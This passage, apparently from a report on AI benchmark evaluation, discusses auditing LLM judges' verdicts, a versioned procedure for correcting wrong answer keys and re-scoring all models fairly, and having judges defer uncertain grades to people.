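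Outsiders can also review the hand-checking if the evaluator publishes it. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that researchers hand-checked a random 20 percent of their judges' results, 272 in all, and agreed with 261. They released the full sheet and the random seed, so anyone can draw the same sample and dispute particular verdicts. The checkers apparently could see the judges' verdicts as they worked, which may have increased agreement.

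### Overruling the key

A pass-rate correction treats the human grades as the truth and can't repair a wrong entry in the key. For that, a benchmark needs a way to overrule the key that doesn't let graders do so whenever they disagree, because the models were usually at fault in the disputes that Berriche and colleagues examined. A limited procedure could work like this:

1. **Apply the key as written.** The score stays reproducible while the dispute is open.
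2. **Flag the dispute.** The judge, a developer or an outsider can do this, but should give evidence. Developers have no reason to appeal credit that their models didn't deserve, so the evaluator should also review a random sample of passed answers.
3. **Have a second grader decide without knowing which model is affected.** *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for LLM judges: hide which experimental condition an output came from. The second grader should see the question, the key, the evidence and several models' answers without names. Berriche and colleagues had people validate their automated checker's findings.
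4. **Log the reason.** Others can then see whether similar disputes get similar decisions.
5. **Correct the key in a numbered version.** The old version should stay available, or nobody can reproduce the old scores.
6. **Re-score every model.** The evaluator needs saved outputs for this, but usually doesn't have to run the models again.

For the NATO question, the log might read:

| Field | Entry |
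|---|---|
| Item and version | NATO membership, version 1.0.0 |
| Dispute | The key is 15, but several models answered 32 |
| Evidence | NATO's current list of members |
| Decision | Key overruled by a second grader who didn't see model names |
| Correction | Key changed to 32 in version 1.0.1 |
| Re-scoring | All saved answers, with a list of every verdict that changed |

In the network's version scheme, the last number changes for bug fixes, the middle one for additions or adjustments, and the first for major redesigns. A corrected key would presumably count as a bug fix, yet it can change scores, so scores from 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 may not be comparable.

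If a fact changes over time, the corrected key also needs dates. A model that answered in April 2025 that Saturn had 274 moons was right, but its answer would fail under a new key of "293".

Re-scoring only the model whose developer complained would be unfair. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and two equally good models each answer 25 of those questions correctly. If one developer appeals and the evaluator corrects only that developer's score, its model moves 2.5 percentage points ahead. The CORE-Bench regrading may have this problem, since it seems to have covered only one model. The researchers who repaired RuleArena's tax keys avoided it by re-scoring three models.

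Wrong keys can distort measures other than accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if its answer is scored as wrong. Princeton University researchers retested agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after removing tasks with known grading errors. Nearly all the agents then did better on predictability, which includes how well an agent's confidence matches its success.

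The second grader shouldn't work for a company whose model is in the comparison. Some disputes shouldn't go to a second grader. In the airline case, the policy itself was unclear, so the benchmark's maintainers have to clarify it. Until they do, they can leave the task out of every model's score.

### Graders that defer when unsure

People can't review every verdict, so it would help if a judge could pick out the ones it is likely to get wrong. Deng and colleagues tested this on short science answers. Their judge, Qwen 2.5-72B, graded each answer ten times, and its verdict counted only if enough of the ten runs agreed. Otherwise it deferred to a person. They raised the required agreement from 55 to 95 percent:

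| | Share graded by the judge | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels, low threshold | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two labels, high threshold | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five labels, low threshold | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five labels, high threshold | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With two labels, the judge had been right on only about 52 percent of the answers that the higher threshold newly sent to people, which is hardly better than a coin flip, so those were good answers to defer. With five labels, it had been right on about 53 percent of the newly deferred answers, which is much better than guessing. People would have to grade nearly half of all the answers, including many that the judge had already graded correctly.

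With two labels, about 16 percent of all verdicts would still be wrong even if people graded every deferred answer correctly, because the judge made those mistakes consistently. A newer judge would probably make fewer of them. But asking a judge the same question again won't reveal many of its errors, because it tends to repeat them. Agreement between different models may be a better sign that a verdict is correct, as it was for Kota's prediction-market questions.
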